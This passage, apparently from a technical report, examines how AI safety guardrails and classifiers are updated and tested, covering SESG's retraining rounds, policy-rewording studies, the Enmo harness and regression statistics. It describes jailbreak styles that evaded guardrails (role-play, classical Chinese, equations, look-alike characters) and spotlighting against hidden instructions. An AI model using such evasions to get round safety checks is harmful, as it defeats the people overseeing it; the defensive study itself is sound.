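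One of the test sets is even smaller than RCV's 300-item gate. It covers dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on a fan during a gas leak, and has 128 harmful items and 56 harmless ones. One wrongly blocked harmless item changes its over-block rate by almost two percentage points.

### Six rounds in production

Ming and colleagues report six rounds in detail. The table gives F1 scores on the threat that started each round. The last column is for AdaptiveGuard, which trains a small adapter when a prompt looks unfamiliar.

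| New threat | Before its round | After its round | After all six | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Requests written as equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

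Each round fixed the problem that prompted it. On these six test sets, scores on earlier threats never fell by as much as one point from one version to the next, so the five-point allowance was never needed. When the researchers repeated the sequence with three other base models, the final version of each scored above 95 on every threat.

A round took 16 hours, or 24 if it needed the extra training, and about two of those hours were human work. Sangfor's staff had previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat and handled three or four a month. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the generating models write poor examples.

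AdaptiveGuard did worst on false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice. Its detector missed both threats entirely, so AdaptiveGuard never trained on them. SESG didn't depend on such a detector, because people had already confirmed the threats. For these two threats, the comparison shows the value of human discovery more than that of full retraining.

The other four rows are a fairer comparison because AdaptiveGuard's adapter trained on all the examples generated for SESG, including those AdaptiveGuard's detector hadn't flagged. AdaptiveGuard sometimes finished sooner than SESG but scored 3 to 12 points lower. That supports full retraining where accuracy matters more than speed.

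The researchers also tested SESG on three sets of published attacks it hadn't trained on. These sets contain no harmless items, so over-blocking can't lower the F1 scores, which make the results look better than the miss rates do. On one set of attacks written in formal logic, the final F1 of 92.4 means about 14% of the attacks got through.

### A drop that the gate did not cover

Ming and colleagues also tracked six general safety benchmarks and concluded that the guardrail kept its broader abilities. Five of the six scores were higher after the last round than at the start, and the sixth was almost unchanged. But that sixth score, on a benchmark from OpenAI's moderation research, fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in the gambling round, then rose to 76.95 in the next.

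General benchmarks aren't among the stated conditions for deployment, so this drop could not have stopped the release. Adding them with the same five-point allowance wouldn't have blocked it either, since the drop was 3.99 points. The gate also compares each version only with the one before it, so small losses can build up. An operator who wanted to protect general performance would need a stricter limit, and separate limits for misses and over-blocking.

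The paper is also inconsistent about where training starts. In the formula that summarises a round, and in the text explaining it, training starts from the deployed guardrail. In the later description of training, each round starts again from the base model so that a bad round leaves no trace, and the experimental details match this. The second account is probably right, but the difference matters to a reviewer. If training starts from the base model, the full set of examples accounts for everything the new model learned after pretraining. If it continues from the deployed model, the reviewer also has to consider what earlier versions learned.

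Even a fresh start doesn't make the rounds fully independent, because the deployed guardrail selects which new examples to keep. If an operator later deleted one round's examples, the selections in later rounds would still reflect a model trained on the deleted ones.

All of these figures come from SESG's developers, and most of the test items come from Sangfor's own traffic. The developers chose the six threats as representative and don't give scores for the other eight that SESG handled. They have released nine test sets, so outsiders can at least check how other guardrails perform on the same threats.

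### Where a person could read the data

In SESG, people act only to confirm the threat and to take over when the system fails. Ming and colleagues keep the confirmation step partly because it makes the system harder to poison with false examples. They also mention a "release review" but don't explain who does it or what it covers. The published process doesn't require anyone to read the generated examples.

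Reading all 4,000 examples at 30 seconds each would take 33 hours, longer than the entire round. In two hours, a reviewer could instead read a random sample of 240. If all 240 labels were correct, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.3% of the batch, or about 50 examples, were wrong. Even if training waited for this check, a round would take 18 to 26 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process.

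## Does a small, readable change mean a small change in behaviour?

Operators judge a retrained classifier by its test results. Those who edit a policy or a list of rules instead hope that a reviewer can tell from the edit which verdicts will change. If that is possible, reviewers could approve many one-line edits just by reading them. Otherwise, a new sentence needs as much testing as a retrained classifier.

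Few people would fully defend either position. Uber's engineers edit plain-language lists, but still put every draft through held-out tests and shadow mode. It is more useful to ask how much a reviewer can infer from the wording before seeing the results.

### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that read a safety policy and judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. They rewrote the policy in ways meant to preserve its meaning, by rearranging sentences, replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moving exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same scope, exceptions, strictness and three other features. The models then judged the same records under the old and new wording.

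Models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers also ran the original policy three times and subtracted this noise from the results. For comparison, they made edits that did change the meaning, either weakening "must not" to "should avoid" or replacing a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Model | Noise from reruns | Exception moved, above noise | "Must not" weakened, above noise | Strict policy made lenient, all changes |
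|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

The largest edit made the policy more lenient, so a reviewer could have predicted the direction of its effect. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The size of the effect was much harder to predict, since the same edit changed a third of one model's verdicts and more than two thirds of another's.

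A smaller edit can change more verdicts than a larger one. In all four small models, moving an exception changed more verdicts than weakening "must not" did, though only slightly more for Gemini. Most reviewers would expect the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol, the study's one frontier model, was no less consistent after a harmless rewrite than after a simple rerun, so better models may reduce the problem.

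Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Their figures support this for the weakened "must not", but not for the switch to a lenient policy, which had a far larger effect than any rewrite. They also classify 18% to 43% of the small models' changed verdicts as unreasonable, because the changes occurred on clear-cut cases after a harmless rewrite. That share seems to include ordinary noise, since 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's changed verdicts also counted as unreasonable, even though rewriting the policy changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning it unchanged.

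In another test, adding version numbers, audit dates and similar notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. At least some of these changes are noise, but an operator can avoid the risk by keeping the version history in a separate file that the classifier never reads.

Reordering the policies can also change verdicts, even though a reviewer comparing the two lists would find every policy still there. *LPG* shuffled the list and found that verdicts stayed consistent on about 80% of items for Qwen3-4B and 87% for DynaGuard-8B. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

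These experiments used fairly short policies, and a model that is stable under one policy may be unstable under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the small models by rewrites of the main policy, but the most affected when the researchers repeated the test with a different policy.

### When 95% of verdicts stay the same

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on posts from Bluesky, a social network, giving them different amounts of the platform's policy. The shortest version had only the definitions of each label, 242 words in all. The longest, at about 3,000 words, added the reasons behind the policy and detailed rules for applying it. Across these versions, 95% to 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same.

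However, the detailed rules also roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. Both findings can be true because violations are rare: people judged only 2.7% of a random sample of posts unsafe. If a classifier flags 80 posts in 1,000 under one policy and only 40 of those under another, 96% of its verdicts are unchanged, but half of the posts it used to flag are no longer flagged. In this case the change was an improvement, since the models had been flagging too many posts, but a reviewer who looked only at the share of unchanged verdicts would have missed it.

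Some edits may do almost nothing. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their verdicts, 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Citations are only a rough guide to what influences a verdict, but they suggest that an operator could reword many of the uncited rules without much effect on similar posts. Llama Guard, trained for a fixed set of harms, performed much worse than the general model it came from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

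### Enmo Safety: small edits under strict limits

Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, a draft from Intel dated November 2026, followed small text edits through four rounds of development. Enmo is a harness, a layer of rules and instructions around a chat model whose weights the operator can't change. It handles each request in four steps:

1. Text patterns look for signs of harm or manipulation and give the request a risk score from 0 to 4.
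2. The harness adds guidance to the model's instructions, depending on which patterns matched.
3. It marks any outside document as data, so that the model doesn't obey instructions hidden in it. This is called spotlighting.
4. If the risk score is high and the reply looks like practical instructions, the harness replaces it with a refusal.

A second language model reads up to eight failures and proposes one edit at a time. It can add or remove a pattern, extend a category of harm, add or change guidance, add a clause to the main prompt, or change the threshold for replacing replies. No new text may exceed 500 characters or contain phrases such as "always comply". The harness stores every version, logs the reason for each edit and can restore an earlier version exactly.

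Each edit also has to pass an acceptance gate. It must not increase unsafe replies or raise refusals of harmless prompts by more than two percentage points, and it must reduce at least one of the two. In the first round of development, the system made 11 distinct proposals. The limits on text stopped five and the gate stopped four, including two that would have increased unsafe replies.

Both accepted edits were clauses meant to reduce needless refusals. The first told the model not to refuse on general legal or terms-of-service grounds when a request fell outside a list of serious harms. The second told it to treat the tools and accounts in a task as available for testing. On the items used for the gate, the first clause cut refusals of harmless prompts from 33.3% to 26.7% without increasing unsafe replies. The second left refusals unchanged and reduced unsafe replies from 1.1% to zero.

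The researchers then ran the harness on new items, with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model it had been developed on, and with GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Measure | No harness | Original harness | After both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Haiku: harmless prompts refused | 25.2% | 28.8% | 23.4% |
| Codex: harmful requests that succeeded | 1.3% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
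| Codex: harmless prompts refused | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The clauses acted as permissions. The list of serious harms didn't include misinformation, which the harness covered in separate guidance, and Haiku began writing persuasive false political posts that it refused to write without the harness. The gate missed this because its test items contained no such failures. Codex had no needless refusals to fix, so the edits could only make it worse.

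The evidence for harm is suggestive but weak. Codex's rise from 5.3% to 10.7% means that four more of the 75 harmful requests succeeded, in a single run. Over all 150 items, the edited harness fixed four of Codex's failures and caused ten new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The harness had also made Codex less safe before either edit.

### Reading caught problems that the tests missed

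The accepted clause about tools began "For benchmark tool-use tasks". The model proposing edits was shown only benchmark failures, so it wrote an instruction about benchmarks. The gate accepted the clause because it improved the scores, but a human reader would immediately notice that it made little sense for real users.

A later version included a clause against refusing automation requests over concerns such as copyright or spam. It caused no measured increase in harm, but Khan and colleagues say they would not release it without human review, because the harness might fail to recognise a harmful request and encourage the model to carry it out. Reading a change can therefore reveal a risk that no test item covers yet, even when the reader can't estimate how often the harm will occur.

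For the second round, the researchers completed the list of harms, showed permissive clauses only when the patterns found no sign of danger, and required each edit to pass on both models. In the third, they found that the measurements had been faulty. The AI judge had counted a summary that mentioned a hidden instruction as obeying it, and a crude detector had labelled the refusals. After correcting these faults, they tested the second-round harness on 290 unused items. It was at least as safe as using no harness on both models, and it reduced Codex's needless refusals from 13.3% to 5.3%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

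The third round also showed that it is hard to judge which text is safe to delete. Spotlighting alone had done as well as the full harness, so the researchers tried a two-sentence prompt for requests that matched no patterns. In one such design, Codex's unsafe replies on the gate's items rose from two to eight, because the longer prompt had been preventing harm that the patterns couldn't detect.

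### The same harness on six models

The final experiment used six chat models and 300 new items. The harness from the second round reduced unsafe replies from 12.9% to 7.1% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 31B, the two least safe models without it. The other four showed no significant change, though the rate for GLM-5.3 Flash rose from 4.0% to 4.9%. Each result came from a single run. The two significant results were among 18 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in that many at the usual 5% level.

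Sixteen of the 34 patterns never matched anything in the tests. The harness seemed to help some models, but through its general instructions and spotlighting rather than the patterns. Whether a pattern matched an attack didn't predict whether the model handled it safely. That comparison isn't conclusive, because the matched attacks may have differed in difficulty from the unmatched ones. Still, a log showing that a new rule fires often is poor evidence that the rule works.

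The patterns could even do harm by failing to match. When no pattern matched a request, the harness added a clause telling the model that no danger had been found and that it should complete the task. Only 4 of 25 harmful tool tasks triggered a pattern, so the model received this clause with the other 21. When the researchers disguised attacks by replacing letters with look-alike digits and symbols, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of the harmful tasks with the harness and none without it. Rewording the clause so that it no longer implied the request was safe brought this back to zero, but it also increased refusals of harmless tool tasks on all four models tested.

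### What applies to classifiers

Enmo controls how a chat model replies, so its error rates don't carry over to safety classifiers. A chat model has been trained to refuse some requests, and an instruction to refuse less can weaken that training across many subjects. A classifier only returns a label. If its rules decide that label directly, as AutoModerator's do, a matching rule predicts the outcome.

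The findings are more relevant to classifiers that read their policy. An exception written for one kind of content could lead such a classifier to allow other kinds, much as Enmo's clauses did. Weng and colleagues' results support this comparison, because their judges return labels and also differed in how they reacted to the same edit. An operator therefore needs to test an edit on the exact model that will read it, and again whenever the model changes. The test should include subjects that the edit doesn't mention.

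### Labelling the items on which two versions disagree

An operator can find out directly what an edit does by labelling a sample of the disagreement set. Suppose the versions disagree on 0.5% of items. A random sample of 400 items from all traffic would contain about two disagreements, and the rest wouldn't help tell the versions apart. About 13% of such samples would contain no disagreements at all. If the operator instead draws 400 items from the disagreement set, every item is informative. Finding 400 disagreements takes about 80,000 items of traffic, which shadow mode can supply quickly on a large platform.

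It is best to sample newly blocked and newly allowed items separately, because one group may be much smaller and the errors in each differ. In the following example, the two versions disagree on 5,000 of a million items, and people label 200 from each group.

| Group | Items | Violations among 200 labelled | Estimated corrections | Estimated negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly blocked | 3,000 | 140 | 2,100 | 900 |
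| Newly allowed | 2,000 | 80 | 1,200 | 800 |

The update fixes about 3,300 errors and introduces about 1,700 (900 wrongful blocks and 800 misses). With samples of this size, the 95% range for the number of new errors is roughly 1,470 to 1,930. Both error rates fall overall, but the reviewer can still read the sampled mistakes and decide whether any are unacceptable.

Labels from routine moderation are a poor substitute. Desai (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop ML systems for platform integrity*, points out that human moderators see only the traffic that the current system sends them. The items that only the new version would block may therefore have no reliable labels. Desai recommends sampling both these items and the ones that both versions block. If both versions block 20,000 items in the example and 90% are violations, the old version caught 18,000 + 800 = 18,800 violations. The new version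 still catches 95.7% of those and adds 2,100 that the old one missed.

Noise can inflate the disagreement set, the items on which the old and new versions give different verdicts. If running the old version twice changes 0.3% of its verdicts, much of a 0.5% difference between old and new may be noise. The operator can measure this noise by running the old version again on the same items. The disagreement set also misses changes in score that don't cross the threshold. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) uses a test that would reveal them. It runs the ShieldGemma model on the same posts with and without a statement that reclaimed slurs don't break the hate speech policy, and records how far each post's score moves.

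A comparison of two versions also can't find mistakes that both make. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1,000 Bluesky posts that resembled moderated ones but had received no label from the platform. People judged 34.6% of them to be violations. If an old and a new classifier both let such posts through, the posts won't appear among their disagreements, so the operator still needs labels for some posts on which the two agree.

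### Describing the differences in rules

After a large update, the disagreement set may contain thousands of items, and a reviewer will want to know what they have in common. Researchers who study model differencing try to describe this in a short list of rules.

The simplest method trains a decision tree to predict whether two versions will disagree, then turns its branches into rules. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) describe one such method, DeltaXplainer, in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*. They tested it on tables of numbers, such as loan applications, by training one model on the original data and another on a partly altered copy. In a loan example, four rules described where the models disagreed. All four applied only to salaries above about 170,825 and particular ranges of age and education.

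The method works best when the differences are concentrated. These are the results on electricity price data when each rule had to cover at least 1% of the items:

| Change to the data | Average number of rules | Share of disagreements found | Share of predicted disagreements that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt shift in some values | 7.5 | 82% | 86% |
| Small random noise | 2 | 25% | 52% |
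| Shuffled values | 30.3 | 51% | 57% |

For small random changes, even an unrestricted tree with more than 60 rules found only 39% of the disagreements. Rewording a policy may likewise change a few scattered verdicts with no obvious theme, and a short list of rules could then give a reviewer a clear but very incomplete account of the update.

In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) build a simple decision tree to imitate each model and make the two trees share their upper branches for as long as possible. Where the branches separate, the reviewer can see which conditions led to different verdicts. For example, both trees might first check whether a post contains a link, after which one checks the age of the account and the other the number of links. An operator can apply the method before anyone has labelled any items, because it needs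 only the two models' outputs, but it doesn't show which model is right.

Posts don't come with columns such as age and salary, so an operator has to choose features that people understand, such as language, length, subject or the rule that a classifier cited. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) takes this approach. In its spam-filter example, the comparison can use the number of links in a message even if neither filter was trained on it. The comparison's rules can describe only the features someone thought to include, so a reviewer should still read a random sample from the disagreement set.

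### Asking reviewers to predict the result

None of these studies tests whether a person who reads an edit can predict its effect. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested something similar in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and then how the output would change if the input changed slightly. The results fitted the common view that decision trees and logistic regression are easier to follow than neural networks. But the model stayed fixed while the input changed, whereas a reviewer has to predict how a new policy will treat the same inputs.

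An experiment on updates could use real edits from several operators, including reworded sentences, moved exceptions, deleted rules and new thresholds. Before seeing any results, reviewers would estimate how many verdicts each edit changes and in which direction, and predict the old and new verdicts on individual items. Half of those items should come from the disagreement set, where the old and new verdicts differ, because in a random sample with 0.5% disagreement, a reviewer who always answered "no change" would be right 99.5% of the time.

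The experiment should also ask reviewers for the correct verdict under the new policy, because people can get this wrong too. *PolicyShiftGuard* found that human judges misclassified well-labelled images when a small clause changed the right answer. If reviewers understand the policy but fail to predict the classifier's verdict, the problem is how the classifier applies the policy. If they misunderstand the policy, the operator should rewrite it.

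A comparison group would make the same predictions knowing only that an update had happened. If reading the edit did little or nothing to improve reviewers' predictions, its readability would still help them trace and undo it, but would not justify less testing. If reviewers could reliably predict the effects of some kinds of edit, such as new thresholds or added rules, an operator could give those a shorter review and save the larger samples for edits whose effects people tend to misjudge.

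## Can regression tests show that an update does no harm?

Since reviewers may not be able to predict an update's effects from its wording, the operator has to measure them. The operator can test every new version on a regression set, which is a fixed collection of labelled cases. If the new version fails cases that the old one passed, the update has broken something. A clean result is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the number of cases and how the operator chose them.

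### What goes into a regression set

A useful set combines four kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Source | What the operator does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Settled cases | Decisions that nobody disputes | Holds the release if any fail |
| Hard cases | Past errors, appeals and known attacks | Compares the failures with the old version's |
| Recent traffic | A random sample from the last few weeks | Estimates the miss rate and over-block rate in use |
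| Minimal pairs | Two items that differ in one feature and need opposite verdicts | Looks for a feature that the classifier ignores |

The first three kinds are similar to the held-out pools that Uber uses for its guardrail. Each kind needs its own score. In a set with 900 settled cases and 100 hard ones, failures on the hard cases could double from 10 to 20 while the overall error rate rose only from 1% to 2%.

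Minimal pairs such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", which differ by one word, expose shortcuts in a classifier. A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" gives both sentences the same verdict. It gets half the sentences right but no pair fully right, so an operator should count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are correct.

The hard cases should also include disguised copies of ordinary violations. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that lose robustness the old model had. The new version may still block a plainly worded threat but miss a disguised copy that the old version caught.

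### HateCheck and the tests that followed

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created an early template for such sets, *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate, then listed 59 things a hate speech classifier should be able to do. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts and clear right answers. Of these tests, 18 cover hateful posts, including threats and posts with deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover acceptable posts that look similar, such as posts that quote abuse to condemn it. Several interviewees had complained that moderation systems flag people for this.

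The team wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from templates with a gap for the name of a group. Five annotators labelled each case. On 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, so the team removed those cases and all others from the same templates, leaving 3,728. The team had already excluded humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

They tested two commercial services, Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja. These are some of the results:

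| Test | Correct verdict | Perspective, accuracy | SiftNinja, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100% | 4.5% |
| Positive statements about a group | Acceptable | 54.0% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Acceptable | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Acceptable | 15.6% | 79.8% |

A single accuracy figure would not have shown these opposite weaknesses. It would also have been misleadingly high for a classifier that blocked everything, which would score 69% because 69% of the cases are hateful.

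An operator has to check the published labels against its own policy before using them. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at protected groups, so it labels "I will hurt you" non-hateful when the target is just an individual. A platform that bans all threats would have to reverse that label.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so translating a regression set can reduce what it covers. The collection has 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), which used it to test a general chatbot.

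By 2026, classifiers that take their policy as input had their own contrasting tests, such as PolicyShiftGuard's. Ming and colleagues released test sets that address a different weakness: most public benchmarks stay fixed while attacks change.

### Fewer changed verdicts are easier to check

Churn is the share of items on which two versions disagree. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) shows why it matters for testing. Suppose an old classifier is right on 90% of items and a new one on 91%. At best, the new version keeps every correct verdict and fixes another 1% of items, so churn is 1%. At worst, it fixes all of the old version's mistakes, which are 10% of items, but gets wrong 9% of items that the old version got right, so churn is 19%.

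Accuracy rises by one point in both cases. In the first, every changed verdict is an improvement, so a reviewer needs to label only about 10 of them to show that the update helps. In the second, only 10 of every 19 changes are improvements, and the reviewer needs almost 1,000 labels.

An ordinary test set may contain too few changed verdicts to show whether an update does harm. Cormier and colleagues give the example of an update that changes the verdict on 0.1% of items, or 10 items in a test of 10,000. At least nine of those ten changes must be improvements for the result to be statistically significant. To have a 95% chance of such a result, the update would need to fix about 26 items, on average, for every one it breaks. With 1,000 changed verdicts, a ratio of about 1.23 to one would be enough.

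### Training a model to keep its old successes

The operator can reduce negative flips during training as well as count them afterwards. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in text classification even after the slightest changes to training. It proposed limiting their number during training, and approximated that limit through distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs.

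Ordinary distillation has a drawback, because the new model also learns to imitate the old one's mistakes. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, prove that it is equivalent to training under a limit on churn, and churn includes corrections. Yan and colleagues therefore give extra weight to the examples that the old model got right. Their training loss is:

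loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum over examples of [(α + β × c) × d]

Here c is 1 if the old model was right about the example and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance between the two models' outputs. The ordinary loss penalises wrong answers. The second part penalises departures from the old model, with weight α on every example and an additional β on examples the old model got right. Yan and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 5, so the penalty for the same departure is six times as large when the old model was right as when it was wrong.

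The table gives their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The share of old mistakes corrected can be calculated from the error rates and negative flips.

| Update | Training loss | Negative flips | Old mistakes corrected | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | Ordinary | 6.44% | 6.39% | 30.29% |
| Same network, trained again | With penalty | 2.35% | 2.12% | 30.47% |
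| Larger network | Ordinary | 4.89% | 9.28% | 25.85% |
| Larger network | With penalty | 2.92% | 6.63% | 26.53% |
| Larger network and more data | Ordinary | 3.56% | 15.09% | 23.81% |
| Larger network and more data | With penalty | 2.44% | 10.23% | 27.90% |

The penalty adds almost no error when the operator only repeats the training. With a larger network, it prevents new mistakes on about 2% of images but loses corrections on nearly 3%. Yan and colleagues say the penalty slightly increases error, which fits the first two updates. In the third, it raises the error rate by four points, and the update loses about a third of its benefit.

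A stronger penalty isn't necessarily safer. When Yan and colleagues raised β to 20, negative flips rose to 6.94%, more than with no penalty. They got the fewest flips by averaging 16 networks, but running 16 classifiers on every post would be too expensive for most operators.

After a policy change, the operator of a safety classifier would have to calculate c from the updated labels, or the penalty would preserve verdicts that are now wrong. The classifier might also miss new categories of harm. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting a model's performance on old classes may leave it undertrained on new ones.

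### Negative flips in language models

Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips on more than 60% of items in some updates. Many of these flips came from summarisation, where even a tiny fall in a summary's score counts as one, so the figure doesn't carry over to yes-or-no verdicts. Updates with smaller gains had more negative flips, which is a more useful finding for a reviewer. *MUSCLE* reduces negative flips with a small trained adapter that mostly keeps the gains.

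An operator who rents a model can't retrain it this way, but can change the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge search results, replacing them with newer versions while keeping the prompt unchanged. One of its two prompts led to many more regressions than the other in nearly all the model families. The paper also found that going back to an older model can break more items than the upgrade did, because the operator loses everything the upgrade had fixed. Rolling back a classifier after several months may therefore need a regression test too.

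Another option is to keep the old version running and use its verdict when the new one seems likely to be wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify when this happens. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and code, it helped more often to measure how far the new model's output had moved from the old model's. No signal was best for every update. Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal numbers, as RCV does.

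*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes a more limited kind of update, which may withhold an answer but never replace it with a different one. The equivalent for moderation would be an update that can only send items to a human reviewer, so it could delay a correct verdict but not reverse it.

### What no failures in 300 cases proves

Suppose an operator draws 300 items at random from those that the old version judged correctly, and the new version gets all 300 right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

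p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

On a platform where the old version made 950,000 correct decisions a day, the new version could still get about 9,500 (1%) of them wrong. When no test case fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

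The calculation assumes a random sample of independent items. Settled cases are neither random nor typical, so a perfect score on them doesn't give an upper limit for the failure rate in live traffic. Cases built from templates aren't independent. HateCheck's test for explicit hatred has 140 cases, with 20 sentences for each of seven groups. If a classifier treats all the groups alike, the test in effect contains 20 cases, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% rather than 2%.

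### Four items fixed and ten broken

When an update fixes some items and breaks others, the usual check is McNemar's test. It uses only the items that one version got right and the other got wrong, and tests whether the difference between the number fixed and the number broken could be due to chance.

The Enmo experiment is a good example, since the edited harness fixed four of one model's failures and caused ten new ones. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, each of the 14 changed items would be like a coin toss. There are 2^14 = 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, and 1,471 of them contain at least ten breakages. Doubling that number, to include results just as lopsided in the other direction, gives:

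p = 2 × 1,471 ÷ 16,384 = 0.18

A gate that rejected updates only for statistically significant harm, at the usual 0.05 threshold, would let this update through, because with 14 changed items it would require at least 12 breakages. If the update really does break five items for every two it fixes, a test with 14 changed items would detect this about 19% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 45 changed items. At Enmo's rate of change, that requires about 480 test items instead of 150.

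It is safer to require proof that the update isn't harmful. The net loss here was six items out of 150, or four percentage points, with an approximate 95% range from one point better to nine points worse. An operator willing to accept a loss of at most two points would reject the update, because the test can't rule out a much larger loss.

A gate that allows no increase at all has a different weakness, because a single item can decide the outcome. Khan and colleagues applied such a gate to the rate of unsafe replies, and it at first rejected an update because a platform error had left one test result missing. The new version had one unsafe reply in 89 items and the old version had one in 90, which the gate treated as an increase. The researchers then changed the gate to compare only items that both versions had completed.

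### Small losses over six rounds

A gate like SESG's, which allows a five-point drop from one version to the next, would allow a total loss of 30 points over six rounds:

| Version | Score | Loss since previous version | Loss since reference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 96 | – | – |
| 1 | 91 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 86 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 76 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 71 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 66 | 5 | 30 |

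The remedy is to keep one snapshot as a fixed reference and apply the same limit to the total loss relative to it. Version 2 would fail this test. The operator can adopt a better version as the new reference, but should never replace the reference with a worse one just because it is more recent. After a policy change, the operator must rerun the reference version on the relabelled cases.

A test with a fixed reference still needs a suitable score. On the published set of classical Chinese attacks that Ming and colleagues used as an extra check, SESG's F1 fell from 97.3 to 94.6 in the gambling round and then to 93.1 in the role-play round. The total loss is less than five points, so it would pass a five-point limit even against a fixed reference. But this set contains only harmful items, so these F1 scores correspond to a rise in the miss rate from about 5% to 13%. A limit on the miss rate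 would have caught this increase.

### How a test set wears out

Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Cormier and colleagues point out that when a team evaluates many changes on the same data, some will look good by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 edits, and each changes 40 verdicts on the test set. If every change is equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, the edits bring no improvement on average. But the best of the 20 will typically correct about 12 more test items than it breaks. If the team releases that edit, the apparent gain will vanish on new traffic.

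The problem gets worse when the team reads the failures and writes the next edit to fix them. Khan and colleagues redesigned their harness based on the first round's test failures, so they had to test the new version on different items. By the third round, one of their benchmarks had only eight unused harmful requests. They presented each in five ways to make 40 test items, which are weaker evidence than 40 separate requests.

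One solution is a hidden set of test cases. Someone outside the team runs the final candidate on it and reports only whether it passed. But engineers can't see which cases failed, which makes faults harder to fix. Once they have seen a case, the operator has to move it to the open set and write another. Repeated attempts also weaken a hidden set. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits ten such updates has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

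Rotation replaces part of the test set on a schedule. At 30 seconds a label, 500 new cases a month take about four hours to label, or 21 hours if five people label each case, as in HateCheck. Scores from before and after a rotation aren't comparable, so the operator also has to run the old classifier on the new cases, which is possible only if they kept a snapshot of it.

### Hosted classifiers that change without notice

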